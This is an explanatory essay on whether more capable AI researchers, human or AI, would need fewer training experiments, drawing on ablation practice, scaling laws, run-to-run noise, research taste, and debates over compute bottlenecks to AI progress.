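# Would More Capable AI Researchers Need Fewer Experiments?

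## What an experiment in machine learning is and how a researcher could need fewer

In machine learning, engineers get a program to behave as they want by fitting numbers to data instead of writing the rules themselves. The program is called a model, and the numbers are called its weights or parameters. A large language model has billions of them. Fitting them is called training, and it takes a lot of computing power, or compute, which researchers often measure in hours on specialised chips called GPUs.

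To build a better model, a developer has to choose its training data, its architecture (the arrangement of computations inside it) and many hyperparameters, which are settings chosen before training starts, such as the learning rate, which sets the size of each update to the weights. Developers can settle few of these choices from textbooks, so they run experiments. An *experiment* is a training or evaluation run done to learn something, whether or not the developer keeps the resulting model. The *final training run* produces the model they will use or release. *Research agents*, AI systems that propose, run and interpret experiments with little human help, now do part of this work. Researchers disagree about whether agents far more capable than people would still need as many experiments as people do.

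If compute for experiments is scarce, whether more capable researchers need fewer experiments affects how fast AI could speed up its own development without more chips. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), an account of how the company's researchers use AI, lists compute as a limit on progress that may matter more as other bottlenecks shrink. The evaluation group METR attributed 80% of the past year's acceleration in Anthropic's research to AI, but *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) puts the share below half after allowing for the extra research compute that Anthropic would have reason to add when its researchers became faster.

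### One experiment, from idea to decision

Hugging Face's *The Smol Training Playbook* (2025) describes how the company built SmolLM3, a language model with 3 billion parameters, and reports many small, ordinary experiments. One examined how training text reaches the model.

The model trains on text in sequences of fixed length, in this case 4,096 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). Most documents are shorter than that, and in the main datasets the team looked at, more than 80% had fewer than 2,000 tokens. Engineers therefore join documents end to end and cut the result into equal pieces, so a model learning to predict a line of Python may be drawing on a recipe that comes before it. The idea was to mask the unrelated documents so that the model could use only earlier text from the same document.

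The team already had some evidence to base a *prior* on. A prior is how likely a researcher thinks each possible result is before running the experiment. Meta's experience with its Llama 3 models had suggested that masking would do little for short texts and help with long ones.

To test a change, researchers need a baseline, a standard recipe to compare it with. Hugging Face used a model with 1 billion parameters, trained on 45 billion tokens of text, which took about a day and a half on eight H100 GPUs, or roughly 300 GPU hours. To make the change, the team switched one line in a configuration file from "false" to "true". They kept everything else the same, because with two changes they couldn't have told which one made the difference. They then compared the new run with the baseline on loss (the model's average error in predicting the next token) and on a set of benchmark tests. The loss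 curves and benchmark scores matched, except for a small gain on one test of physical common sense.

The experiment found that masking had almost no effect and did no harm on short sequences. The team adopted it because it speeds up training on long sequences, and SmolLM3 would later train on sequences of 64,000 tokens. Z-loss, a penalty that keeps a model's raw outputs from growing too large, also made no difference to loss or test scores, but the team left it out because their version slowed training. In both cases, the team decided for reasons outside the measurements.

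The team ran more than 100 of these experiments, which practitioners call ablations. The ablations, debugging and a restart together used 161,280 GPU hours, compared with 276,480 for the final training run. A single test on the small baseline used only about a thousandth as much compute as the final run. The total is large because there were so many tests and because some used the full 3-billion-parameter model.

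### Three ways to learn more from the same compute

With a fixed number of GPUs, a researcher can run more experiments (usually by making each one smaller), learn more from each result, or choose better experiments. These are usually called throughput, modelling efficiency and exploration quality.

Researchers can increase throughput by running experiments on smaller models. According to Wang, Wu and Lyu (2025), in *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?*, data teams at the leading AI companies routinely use a *proxy model*, a small model on which they choose settings or data for a large one. To test how well such choices carry over, Magnusson, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *DataDecide*, trained 1,050 models using 25 collections of training text and 14 model sizes, from 4 million to 1 billion parameters. For any two collections, they checked whether the one that produced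 the better model at 150 million parameters also did so at 1 billion. It did about 80% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. Compute in their set-up grows with the square of model size, so the smaller run uses about 2% as much.

One can also train at several small sizes and extrapolate with a *scaling law*, a fitted formula that relates a model's error to its size, data or compute. Magnusson and colleagues used this one:

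$$L(C) = \frac{A}{C^{\alpha}} + E$$

Here $L$ is the loss, $C$ is the compute, and $E$ is the error that would remain however much compute one added. The researcher fits $A$, $\alpha$ and $E$ to the small runs. None of the eight variants of the method tested was a more efficient way to pick the better collections than ranking them at one small size.

Small runs can also mislead because, as Wang and colleagues found, a minor change in hyperparameters can reverse which dataset looks better, since the best settings differ from one dataset to the next. They argue that a developer needs to know which dataset does best when each is trained at its own best settings. Tuning every small run separately would take a lot of compute, so they train the small models at a reduced learning rate. Across 23 data recipes, the results correlated strongly with those from fully tuned large models. Practitioners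 also disagree about when a failure at small scale is a good reason to reject a method. Hugging Face treats a change that hurts at small scale as safe to reject. But one of the five AI researchers whom the research organisation Forethought interviewed for *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) thought that some methods fail in small models and work in large ones. The researcher's example was reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers. It may do nothing for GPT-2 yet works on GPT-4, so a lab that strictly applied Hugging Face's rule might have rejected it.

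Throughput also goes up when researchers catch bugs before a run, stop hopeless runs early, or find more efficient algorithms. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) argues that once algorithms are twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many experiments on models of a given ability.

To learn more from each result, a researcher largely has to cope with noise. A training run involves random choices, such as the starting weights and the order of the data, which are fixed by a number called the *seed*. Repeating the same recipe with a different seed changes the score, and the spread of scores across seeds is the *run-to-run variance*. At 1 billion parameters, Magnusson and colleagues found standard deviations as high as 2 percentage points of accuracy for some recipes. With that much noise, a one-point gain in a single comparison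 is very weak evidence of a real improvement, and detecting a gain of that size at two standard errors would take about 32 runs of each recipe.

Better measurement can recover some of the information that noise hides. A multiple-choice benchmark normally marks each answer right or wrong. Magnusson and colleagues also recorded the probability that the model assigned to the right answer, which can rise well before the model starts to pick it. With this measure, they could correctly predict more than 80% of comparisons on several benchmarks from runs that used 0.01% of the larger model's compute.

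That leaves choosing better experiments, which takes *research taste*, or skill at choosing problems and experiments and judging what results mean. On one view, researchers can only acquire it by running experiments. Forethought's interviewees disagreed about how much there is to gain. One said that many researchers already select experiments very well, and that noise in the data limits how good anyone can get. Another suspected that a small share of experiments produces most of the value, in which case a researcher who chooses those more often could gain a lot.

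*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measures this skill. A researcher, human or AI, describes an experiment, and a separate AI coder writes it, runs it on a single H100 and reports back. The researcher then designs the next experiment, and the cycle repeats until 40 GPU hours have been used or 120 hours have passed. Everyone gets the same coder, so the researcher's own programming ability matters much less. The score is a *compute multiplier*, the compute a reference researcher needs to reach a given result divided by the compute the tested researcher needs to reach it. If the reference is a human expert who needs 40 GPU hours and a model needs 20, the model's multiplier is 2. The best model tested scored 2.3.

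The experiments in those hours run one after another, which affects what the multiplier means. A researcher with twice the time has more rounds to learn from results, whereas twice as many chips only allow more experiments in each round.

### What a prior is worth

Suppose a researcher has 1,024 candidate designs, exactly one of which works, and all are equally likely to be the one. Testing them one by one takes about 512 trials on average. An ideal yes-or-no experiment would rule out half of the remaining designs, so ten such experiments would leave only one. If sound reasoning first narrows the field to 16, testing one by one takes about 8 trials on average, and four ideal experiments are enough.

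| Designs still possible at the start | Average trials, one design at a time | Experiments that halve the field |
|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | about 512 | 10 |
| 16 | about 8 | 4 |

The same reasoning cuts the work by a factor of 64 for the researcher who tests designs one at a time, and by a factor of 2.5 for the one who already runs ideal experiments. So how much compute a good prior saves depends on how wasteful the experiments were to begin with.

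Each experiment can sometimes halve the number of remaining designs. The 1,024 designs could be all the combinations of ten on-off choices. If each choice helps or hurts regardless of the others, the researcher can find the best combination with ten experiments, one per choice. But Hugging Face warns that the components of a training recipe often interact. In the worst case, a design works only with all ten choices set correctly, so changing one choice almost never produces a visible change and the researcher has to try combinations one at a time. Noisy results also increase the number of experiments needed. If each yes-or-no answer were right only 80% of the time, with independent errors, the information-theoretic minimum would be about 36 experiments for the full field and about 14 for the field of 16.

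The reasoning also has to be sound. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the working design is not among the 16 at all. A researcher who tries the shortlist first and then the rest, one by one, now needs about 60 trials on average instead of 8, because the one search in ten that misses the shortlist averages more than 500. Plausible reasoning about training is sometimes wrong. Hugging Face gives the example of a vast archive of scientific papers, which looks like excellent training text but can make small models worse.

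### Three claims that people run together

The claim that better AI researchers will need fewer experiments could mean that theory will make most experiments unnecessary. In the example, researchers would narrow the 1,024 designs to one or two by reasoning, then do a run or two to confirm. This is the strongest version of the claim, and it requires that researchers can work out the result of a training run in advance. It fails to the extent that training is *computationally irreducible*, meaning that no way of finding the outcome is much quicker than running the process.

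A more modest claim is that a better researcher needs fewer experiments per finding, for example four instead of ten. On this view experiments are still indispensable, and their total number need not fall, since a lab that learns more from each experiment has good reason to run more of them. At OpenAI, the number of experiments per active experimenter reached a record in August 2026 as researchers took up coding agents, but the company's compute had grown too. That count doesn't show how many experiments each finding took.

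Or a better researcher might need just as many experiments, but smaller ones. Ten runs at 150 million parameters use about a fifth as much compute as one run at 1 billion, and this saving doesn't require anyone to predict results. It does depend on whether results carry over from small models to large ones, and whether the researcher can tell when they won't.

These claims need different evidence. Forethought imagines a sceptic who objects that "ML is empirical" and that researchers have to run the experiments to know what works. That is a good argument against replacing experiments with theory, but it doesn't show that a researcher couldn't run four experiments instead of ten, or run all ten on a much smaller model.

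## The case that reasoning can replace most experiments

People who expect reasoning to replace most experiments can start by arguing that scientists get little out of the evidence they already have. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long written about the risks of advanced AI, made this argument in his short story *That Alien Message* (2008). He was writing about physics, so the argument needs some adapting before it applies to training runs.

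### How much an ideal reasoner could learn from the same data

In the story, the average person has an IQ of 140 and potential Einsteins are a thousand times as common as in our world. One night the stars begin to change brightness, one star each second, and each change carries one bit of a message. The signal stops after about a month and a half, at 4,194,304 bits, and the next batch comes ten years later. In the meantime, physicists and cryptographers notice that the bits form a grid, and some of them work out that the grid is a flat picture of objects in a five-dimensional space. To test this, they show gifted students only the first 32 rows and see how well the students' models predict the other 224. The second batch fits the five-dimensional theory and rules out its main rival. The third makes them correct their physics, and by the fifth almost nothing surprises them.

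Yudkowsky argues that one bit of data, like an ideal yes-or-no experiment, can be expected to rule out at most half of the remaining probability. At that rate, 20 bits would be enough to single out one hypothesis in a million, and a few million bits could in principle distinguish far more hypotheses than anyone could list. The laws of physics are short enough to write down, so identifying them shouldn't take many bits.

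There is also a formal standard for using evidence perfectly, called Solomonoff induction. It covers every hypothesis that a computer program can express, and gives shorter programs more weight:

$$P(h) \propto 2^{-\ell(h)}$$

Here $\ell(h)$ is the length in bits of the program for hypothesis $h$. Each new observation eliminates the programs that predicted something else, and their probability shifts to the programs that remain. Human science falls far short of this standard, and Yudkowsky concludes that there is a lot of room to improve on it. In his best-known example, a superintelligence watching a falling apple through a webcam would be considering general relativity by the third frame.

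*Einstein's Speed* (2008) argues that Einstein partly replaced experiments with reasoning when he developed his theory of gravity. He had almost no new data on gravity, but he had a strong prior about what physical laws look like. For example, he thought that someone in a closed room shouldn't be able to tell whether the room was accelerating or the rest of the universe was. Such principles ruled out most possible laws of gravity. He took the simplest one left, and it explained a small drift in Mercury's orbit that Newton's theory couldn't.

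Records of past training runs are machine learning's equivalent of old astronomical data. If researchers use those records as poorly as Yudkowsky thinks physicists use their data, a much better reasoner could use old runs to answer questions that people would start new runs to answer. This version of the argument is fairly strong because it doesn't require reasoning without data.

In a comment on *Einstein's Speed*, however, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson pointed out that Einstein abandoned the principle that leads to the right equations between 1913 and 1915. A main reason he returned to it was that his substitute theory predicted only half of Mercury's drift. Yudkowsky accepted the correction. Einstein therefore used data to correct his reasoning, but astronomers had collected those data decades earlier. An AI researcher could likewise test an idea against old logs without training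 anything, if the logs happen to include a case where the right and wrong ideas predict different results.

Yudkowsky also warns that people remember the armchair thinkers who turned out to be right. He advises against relying on armchair reasoning unless experiments are very costly or dangerous. Large training runs are very costly, so machine learning may be one of his exceptions.

### A reasoner that someone could build

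No machine can carry out Solomonoff induction, because it would require running every possible program, including those that never stop. Yudkowsky describes this ideal by imagining infinite computing power. He says he would bet, though not at extreme odds, that even a superintelligence will never come close to using its data efficiently. His argument depends only on the weaker claim that humans use data far less efficiently than the best machines that could be built.

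The halving rule counts bits of data but leaves out the work of finding what each hypothesis predicts, which is a bigger problem for machine learning than for physics. Newton's theory predicts an apple's path in a line of algebra. But if training is computationally irreducible, even a researcher with a hypothesis about how a network learns would have to train on both of two datasets to find out which gives the better model. An AI researcher also runs on chips, so its thinking may use compute that could have gone to experiments.

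A computational physicist who writes as titotal objects instead, in *Could a Superintelligence Deduce General Relativity from a Falling Apple?* (2023), that the apple video doesn't contain the necessary information. The first few frames are very informative, but once it is clear that the apple accelerates at a constant rate, later frames add little. They also can't show that masses attract each other. Two apples half a metre apart attract each other with a force of about two trillionths of a newton, and a gentle breeze pushes on an apple about ten billion times harder. Henry Cavendish had to build special equipment to measure that kind of force, including a 160-kilogram ball and a cage to keep out the wind.

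Training logs can have the same gap. A log of runs at a single learning rate may not show which of two datasets is better when each is used with its own best settings. A good reasoner might notice what is missing, but would then have to run the experiment. titotal accepts that an AI given the same information as people could work out the laws of physics far faster than they did, and that a real AI would have much more data than three frames. How much this objection matters for AI research depends on how much the existing logs contain.

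### Davidson's arguments against a compute ceiling

Tom Davidson, who wrote Forethought's note on compute bottlenecks, approaches the question through economics. He is answering the objection that if compute stays fixed, progress will hit a ceiling however many AI researchers there are. Economists often model such ceilings with this formula, in which he gives both inputs equal weight:

$$Y = \left[\tfrac{1}{2}K^{\rho} + \tfrac{1}{2}L^{\rho}\right]^{1/\rho}$$

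Here $Y$ is the speed of progress, $K$ is compute, $L$ is the amount of thinking that researchers do, and $\rho$ measures how easily compute and thinking can replace each other. If $\rho$ is below zero and $K$ stays at 1, unlimited thinking can't raise $Y$ above $2^{-1/\rho}$. An estimate from American manufacturing puts $\rho$ at about −0.4, which would cap progress at about 6 times today's speed. Estimates from across the economy run from −1.2 to −0.15, which would put the cap between about 2 and 100 times today's speed. Davidson finds any cap below 10 implausible for AI research.

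One of Davidson's reasons is that these estimates come from changes in the number of workers. They don't cover increases in how smart workers are or how fast they think, which could matter a lot in research. He cites a survey in which AI researchers guessed that progress would be about six times as fast if everyone were as good as the top employee instead of the median one. One reply to his note imagined a company with OpenAI's resources whose staff think ten times more slowly, and whose best researcher is about as good as OpenAI's median technical employee. If that company would make much slower progress, it would be a strange coincidence for the gains from ability to stop at exactly the level of OpenAI's current staff. Davidson thought this a strong argument, but said a sceptic could answer that the slow company wouldn't have time to write code for all the experiments its chips could run,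 whereas researchers at real labs say they want more compute.

Davidson also expects researchers to extrapolate from smaller runs. A sceptic can reply that progress depends on the number of experiments near the size of the largest models, say those using 1% of a lab's compute. He answers that the world has enough compute for fewer such runs than ten years ago, because the largest training runs have grown faster than the total supply of compute, yet algorithmic progress hasn't slowed. This is less convincing for any single lab, because its number of large experiments needn't fall as its final training run grows. A lab that spends half as much on experiments as on its final run can afford 500 experiments at 0.1% of that run's size, whether the final run costs $1 million or $100 million.

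Whether small runs are enough depends on the improvement a researcher is looking for. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025), whose figures are reported in Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026), compared the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, with the older LSTM. In runs of about $10^{15}$ arithmetic operations, the Transformer needed about 6 times less compute to reach the same loss. At $10^{17}$ it needed 28 times less, so the advantage roughly doubled with each tenfold increase in compute. Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated to an advantage of about 91 times at the size of the first Transformers. A researcher with only the small runs could have seen that the Transformer was worth scaling up.

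A second big improvement would have been much harder to spot. In 2022 developers replaced their rule for dividing compute between model size and training data. The new rule is at least ten times as efficient for the largest models, but the two do about equally well at $10^{20}$ operations, close to the size of Hugging Face's small test runs, so a comparison at that size would have given developers no reason to switch. Byrnes (2026), in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress*, suggests that the mistake lasted so long partly because finding it took many very large runs.

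Stopping experiments early could also save a lot of compute. If a researcher starts ten equally long runs and can stop nine of them a tenth of the way through, they use the compute of 1.9 full runs instead of ten. But some good methods start slowly, so the researcher has to know which early results to trust. Short runs and small runs are still experiments, so they save compute without replacing testing.

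Davidson's broadest argument is that it is enough if one route to better AI works without heavy compute. The economists' formula treats compute as an input that every kind of progress needs. But researchers could design much better experiments, improve the software and tools around an existing model, or use a model's output as training data for the next one. If any of these can go far without much compute, researchers will switch to it. This is a good reason to doubt a ceiling taken from manufacturing. However, the argument doesn't identify a route that works, and some of the candidates are also limited by compute. For example, generating training data and training on it both take compute.

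Davidson's best guess is that $\rho$ lies between −0.2 and 0, which would allow progress at least 32 times as fast as today's. He gives a 10–40% chance that, within a year, better algorithms alone could have the same effect as increasing training compute 100,000-fold.

### Simulating a network by thought

Davidson also describes an extreme case, which he thinks came from the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt. Training a network is just arithmetic, so unlimited AI researchers could do all of it in their heads and get the result of any experiment without running it on a computer. In the limit, thinking can replace compute completely, so any formula with a fixed ceiling must eventually be wrong.

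Davidson calls the example a toy and says it obviously won't be feasible, and a rough calculation supports this. Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token of text, so Hugging Face's small baseline, with 1 billion parameters and 45 billion tokens, took about $2.7 \times 10^{20}$ operations. If all 8 billion people on Earth did one operation per second without a break, they would need about a thousand years to do that many.

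AI researchers would be faster, but they need chips to think. A language model with 1 billion parameters uses about 2 billion operations to produce a token. If it worked out one multiplication per token, simulating a training run would take billions of times as much compute as running it. The researchers also wouldn't have found a shortcut, since they would still be going through every step of the run. The example rules out a limit on reasoning that would hold even with unlimited thinking, but it doesn't help estimate what a large but finite number of AI researchers could do.

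### Byrnes and the simple core of intelligence

Steven Byrnes, who works on the safety of AI that learns as the brain does, gives perhaps the boldest estimate of how little research might be needed. His *Foom & Doom 1* (2025) argues that superintelligence, meaning AI that figures things out much better and faster than people in essentially every field, will come from a different kind of AI than large language models. Once that kind does anything impressive, he expects reaching superintelligence to take perhaps 0 to 30 more person-years of research. He says *AI 2027*, a detailed forecast of rapid AI progress, puts the same gap at millions of person-years.

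Byrnes's main evidence is the human brain. Its design has to fit in a genome of about 25,000 genes that also specifies the rest of the body, and not much evolution separates people from chimpanzees. Yet people with the same brain design went on to invent farming, science and rockets. Byrnes infers that there is a fairly simple learning algorithm that researchers haven't found yet.

He also thinks it would need very little compute. He guesses that one gaming GPU could train a human-level system, with a thousandth of the compute that went into the leading language models of 2022. Companies could then repeat experiments quickly and cheaply, so his estimate doesn't depend on anyone predicting their results. He can't see what would hold up progress after the first impressive results. He compares the new AI to AlphaZero, a program that learned board games by playing against itself. Getting AlphaZero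 to the level of a skilled human took a lot of work, but getting it far beyond that level took little more.

Byrnes's critics doubt that a simple algorithm would be quick to perfect. Greenblatt pointed out that a 30-page guide could explain the core of a modern language model, but that such models still took many years of research to develop. He expects early versions of any new approach to be much less efficient than the brain, perhaps by a factor of 1,000, and improvements to take time. In that case, a company with a large cluster would probably succeed before anyone with a gaming GPU. Another critic argued that because evolution works by small changes that each have to be useful, the brain's algorithm may combine many separate inventions, perhaps 20, and each could be hard to find.

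Byrnes replied that a system with only some of the parts wouldn't do anything that language models can't already do, and would become impressive only when it was nearly complete. That may be true, but it makes the figure of 0 to 30 person-years much less useful for estimating how many experiments research takes, because the count starts after most of the discoveries. Byrnes says that getting to that point takes a lot of work, much of it by researchers trying out small models. He also expected language models to remain research aids comparable to search engines and programming libraries, but research agents are already more than that.

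### What hindsight would have been worth

Another way to test the position is to ask what people could have done on old computers with today's knowledge. If they could have built much better models on the same machines, they lacked ideas more than compute.

In 2022 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy tried this with a network that Yann LeCun and colleagues had built in 1989 to read handwritten digits from postcodes. The original had 9,760 parameters, learned from 7,291 small images and took three days to train on a workstation. Karpathy trained his version on a laptop in about 90 seconds. The original images were lost, so he used similar ones. His version misread 4.09% of the test digits, compared with 5.00% in 1989. He then added modern methods one after another.

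| Version (each keeps the earlier changes) | Passes through the training images | Test error |
|---|---|---|
| 1989 design, rebuilt | 23 | 4.09% |
| Modern measure of error for training | 23 | 4.38% |
| AdamW, a newer way of updating the weights | 23 | 3.59% |
| Extra images, shifted by up to one pixel | 60 | 2.19% |
| Dropout (switching off random units in training) and simpler units | 80 | 1.59% |

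Together the changes removed about 60% of the errors, with the same training images and without slowing the network in use. Training on the 1989 workstation would have taken nearly 12 days instead of three. LeCun's team could have trained for that long and built a much better network on the same computer if they had thought of these changes.

Karpathy's nanochat, a small language model, matches OpenAI's GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests and costs about $73 to train, while GPT-2 cost about $43,000 in 2019. Byrnes roughly breaks down this 600-fold saving into factors of 6 from cheaper hardware, 5 from better learning algorithms, 2.5 from using the hardware more efficiently and 8 from better data. If he is about right, what people have learned since 2019, including how to choose training text, has cut the cost of training by a factor of about 100.

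One objection is that people learned these things by running experiments. Dropout and AdamW date from the 2010s, after researchers had spent years training networks on much faster machines. Even with that hindsight, Karpathy had to test which ideas would help. The modern error measure, which he expected to be an improvement, eliminated mistakes on the training images but slightly increased them on the test images. A small version of the Transformer for images did worse than the old design. Each trial took him minutes but would have taken LeCun's team days. Dropout also needed longer training, so a researcher who stopped weak-looking runs early might have rejected it.

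The ideas also produce smaller gains on old computers. Karpathy soon ran out of easy gains, and thought that in 1989 he would eventually have needed a bigger computer to go further. Gundlach and colleagues tested key language-model innovations in small runs and could account for less than a factor of 10 of the estimated 22,000-fold gain in training efficiency between 2012 and 2023. Forethought reports projections in which algorithms became about 21,400 times as efficient between 2017 and 2025 with actual compute growth, but only 155 times as efficient with compute held at $10^{18}$ operations. Replacing the LSTM with the Transformer accounts for almost all of the 155-fold gain.

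DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from a company with limited access to the best chips, fits this pattern. According to Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, its final training run took 2.8 million GPU hours, while Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model took 30.8 million on more powerful chips. But the innovations that helped most work best at large scale.

A factor of 155 is still a very large saving. It shows that much better designs can exist long before anyone finds them, but not that reasoning alone could have found them. Evidence for that would be cases where someone derived a better method from theory and experiments only confirmed it, as may be true of some recent work on how to set the learning rate for large models.

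## The case that machine learning cannot be done without experiments

Sceptics answer that people usually find better methods by trying things, and that the theory comes later, if at all. For example, most language models now use a variant of one small part of the Transformer, and nobody could explain this variant when it appeared.

### A design that worked without a theory

A Transformer contains many blocks called feed-forward layers. The standard block multiplies its input $x$ by a matrix of weights, sets negative numbers to zero (an operation called ReLU), and multiplies the result by a second matrix:

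$$\max(xW_1, 0)\,W_2$$

Shazeer (2020), in *GLU Variants Improve Transformer*, tried gated blocks instead. These multiply the input by two matrices separately and use one result to turn each number in the other up or down. One of them, SwiGLU, looks like this:

$$(\mathrm{Swish}(xW) \otimes xV)\,W_2$$

Here $\otimes$ multiplies matching entries, and Swish is a smooth curve that resembles ReLU. A third matrix would add parameters and compute, so Shazeer cut the block's inner width from 3,072 to 2,048 to keep both the same. He trained eight designs in full, and trained each one four more times for an eighth as long to measure the run-to-run variance.

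| Feed-forward layer | Gated? | Loss, short runs | Loss, full run |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU (standard) | No | 1.997 | 1.677 |
| GELU | No | 1.983 | 1.679 |
| Swish | No | 1.994 | 1.683 |
| GLU (the original gate) | Yes | 1.982 | 1.663 |
| Bilinear (no curve at all) | Yes | 1.960 | 1.648 |
| ReGLU | Yes | 1.953 | 1.645 |
| SwiGLU | Yes | 1.944 | 1.636 |
| GEGLU | Yes | 1.942 | 1.633 |

Repeated short runs of the same design had a standard deviation of 0.010 or less, so chance can't explain the gap between the standard block and the best gated ones. This ranking would have been hard to predict by reasoning about the parts. For example, the original gate got better when Shazeer removed its curve. He offered no explanation for the results, which he attributed to "divine benevolence".

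*Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?* (2021) compared many published changes to the Transformer and found again that gated blocks beat the standard one, while several other changes did worse than the unmodified Transformer. By 2024, SwiGLU was the most widely used variant in recent language models, according to *Dependency-Aware Semi-Structured Sparsity of GLU Variants in Large Language Models* (2024). *The Devil is in the Condition Numbers* (2026) still described the reasons for SwiGLU's success as poorly understood, and looked for an explanation in how gating affects training.

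But the paper is also evidence that a researcher with good taste can manage with few experiments. Shazeer combined a gate that other researchers had published in 2016 with curves that people already used, rather than searching through thousands of possible blocks. At the speed he reports, a full run took about 22 hours on his cluster, and all 40 pre-training runs would have taken about 11 days one after another. He could have used even less compute, because the five gated designs finished in the same order in the short runs as in the full ones. One short run of each design would very likely have been enough to pick a gated block, and together those runs would have used as much compute as a single full run. These figures count only the runs in the paper, not anything he tried before.

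### Sourbut's argument about taste

Oliver Sourbut, who writes about AI safety and governance, offers an account of where a good shortlist like Shazeer's comes from. He asks readers to imagine that they are inhumanly fast, the best reasoner in the world, and know as much as everyone else combined. They would still have to do research to find out things that nobody knows yet. Reasoning would help them plan that research, because they could think through many possible experiments, drop the weak ones and improve the rest. But dropping an experiment requires judging that its result would teach them less than another's, and that judgment is research taste. Sourbut suspects that when taste is weak, more reasoning soon adds little.

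He then argues that taste is specific to a field. Evolution gave children an instinct for play, which teaches them to control their bodies and get on with others, but nobody is born with a feel for which experiment would reveal the most about a new material. Some general habits carry over between fields, such as keeping an open mind and looking for surprises, but experts who change fields almost always need experience in the new one before they can contribute. They learn more from doing research than from reading about it, because much of what good researchers know is unwritten or secret.

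A researcher's taste in what to try also becomes less reliable as the field moves on, and in a field as fast as AI this can happen very quickly. A brilliant reasoner that had absorbed every lab's past experience would therefore choose well at first, but its choices would get worse unless it kept experimenting.

A toy model gives an idea of what this would mean for the number of experiments. Let $E$ be the number of experiments a year and $T$ the researcher's taste, and suppose that progress is $P = E \times T$. Each experiment adds an amount $s$ to taste, and taste goes stale at a rate $kP$, so faster progress wears it out sooner. Taste stays level when $sE = kPT$, which gives:

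$$P = E\sqrt{\frac{s}{k}}$$

In the model, there is no progress without experiments, as Sourbut's argument requires, but a researcher who learns four times as much from each experiment can progress at the same pace with half as many. The model leaves out planning and treats all experiments as equal, so the exact trade-off means little. But it shows that someone can accept every step of the argument and still expect better researchers to need fewer experiments.

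Sourbut accepts this. He insists that nobody can skip exploration, but says that a more intelligent researcher can explore more efficiently by choosing better experiments and learning more from each one. He also allows that experimenting inside a perfect simulation would look a bit like skipping experiments, though for a training run the closest thing to one may be the run itself.

Davidson gave the best reply in the comments on Forethought's note about compute bottlenecks. Suppose it takes 1,000 experiments to move the field forward one step. A human expert might see 10 of them, but AI researchers that share everything they learn would see all 1,000. He expects them to collect more relevant experience in under a year than a human expert gets in a lifetime. Sourbut answered that people in the same lab already learn a lot from each other, and that research taste learned from old data becomes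 outdated. But he thought that he and Davidson were reasoning in basically the same way with somewhat different numbers, and that a year might be enough in software, where AI can get experience without robots or laboratories.

Davidson's reply is fairly strong for AI research because the work is mostly software. The AI researchers wouldn't need extra experiments to develop taste, since they would learn from the ones the lab was running anyway. But someone still has to run the first 1,000 experiments, and neither of them estimates how many more the next step would take once taste had improved.

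### Thinkism and the bitter lesson

The technology writer Kevin Kelly made a broader version of the argument in *Thinkism* (2008), his name for the belief that thinking hard enough about a problem will solve it. Responding to predictions that a superintelligence would cure diseases and end ageing within a few years, Kelly argued that no intelligence could work out how the body works just by reading all the existing literature and thinking about it, and that physicists a thousand times smarter would learn nothing new without a particle collider. Experiments on living things also take months or years, because processes in cells can't be sped up. A simulation could run faster, but scientists would have to check it against real cells at the speed the cells work.

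The argument that experiments are slow applies poorly to machine learning. Networks have no metabolism, and better chips or code can shorten test runs like Hugging Face's small ones, which took a day and a half each. Missing data is a more serious problem, and the best reply to it is Yudkowsky's argument that people make poor use of the data they have. Kelly doesn't show that the literature on ageing contains too little data, although he is probably right. He also agrees that AI should speed up discovery. Even if he is right about everything, he has shown only that researchers need some experiments, not how many.

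Sceptics also have evidence from the history of AI. In *The Bitter Lesson*, the reinforcement learning researcher Rich Sutton (2019) argues that over 70 years of research, general methods that use a lot of computation have beaten methods built on human knowledge. The program that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search, while most computer-chess researchers had been trying to build in an understanding of the game. The same thing happened in Go about 20 years later. In a speech recognition competition in the 1970s, statistical methods beat systems based on knowledge of words, speech sounds and the human vocal tract. Vision researchers later replaced hand-designed features, such as edges, with neural networks that learn their own.

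These cases suggest that researchers' priors can mislead them. According to Sutton, building in human knowledge always helps at first, which is why researchers like it, but it later stops helping and can slow the field's progress. Someone who relied on reasoning and a few early experiments could easily have chosen the wrong approach.

They show much less about how many experiments research takes. Sutton is writing about the compute that an AI system uses to search and learn, not the compute that researchers use to compare designs. His lesson could even save experiments, since a speech researcher who believed it in the 1970s could have skipped years of work on hand-written rules. The methods that won also kept some human insight. Modern vision networks, for example, still use convolution, which applies the same small filter all over an image. But if the lesson also applies to research itself,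 the best AI researchers might be the ones that search through the most designs, and they would run more experiments than people do.

### What five researchers guessed

None of these arguments includes an estimate of how much compute better experiments could save. Forethought interviewed five current or former employees of leading AI companies in March 2024 and published the interviews in March 2025. It asked them to imagine that 30 digital copies replaced each employee at their company, and that each copy thought 30 times as fast as a person, making 900 times as much thinking in total. Compute for experiments would keep growing at its usual rate, and the copies would run on separate compute.

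The researchers guessed that AI progress would be between 2 and 20 times as fast, and stressed how uncertain they were. Most said the main constraint was the time needed to run experiments. One said experiments were already queuing for compute.

| Researcher | Overall progress | Experiments sped up by better design | Experiments sped up by using smaller runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 to 2.5 times | 1.15 times | 1.05 times |
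| 2 | 3.3 times | Less than 1.5 to 2 times | More than 1.5 to 2 times |
| 3 | 20 times | 2 to 4 times | 10 times |
| 4 | 2.5 to 3.3 times | 2 to 5 times | "Massively" |
| 5 | 5 to 10 times | 1.1 to 1.15 times | 1.15 to 1.2 times |

(The overall figures are for ten years of normal progress, except that Researcher 2 considered five years and Researcher 3 considered 60. Researcher 2 compared design and smaller runs with fixing all bugs, worth 1.5 to 2 times.)

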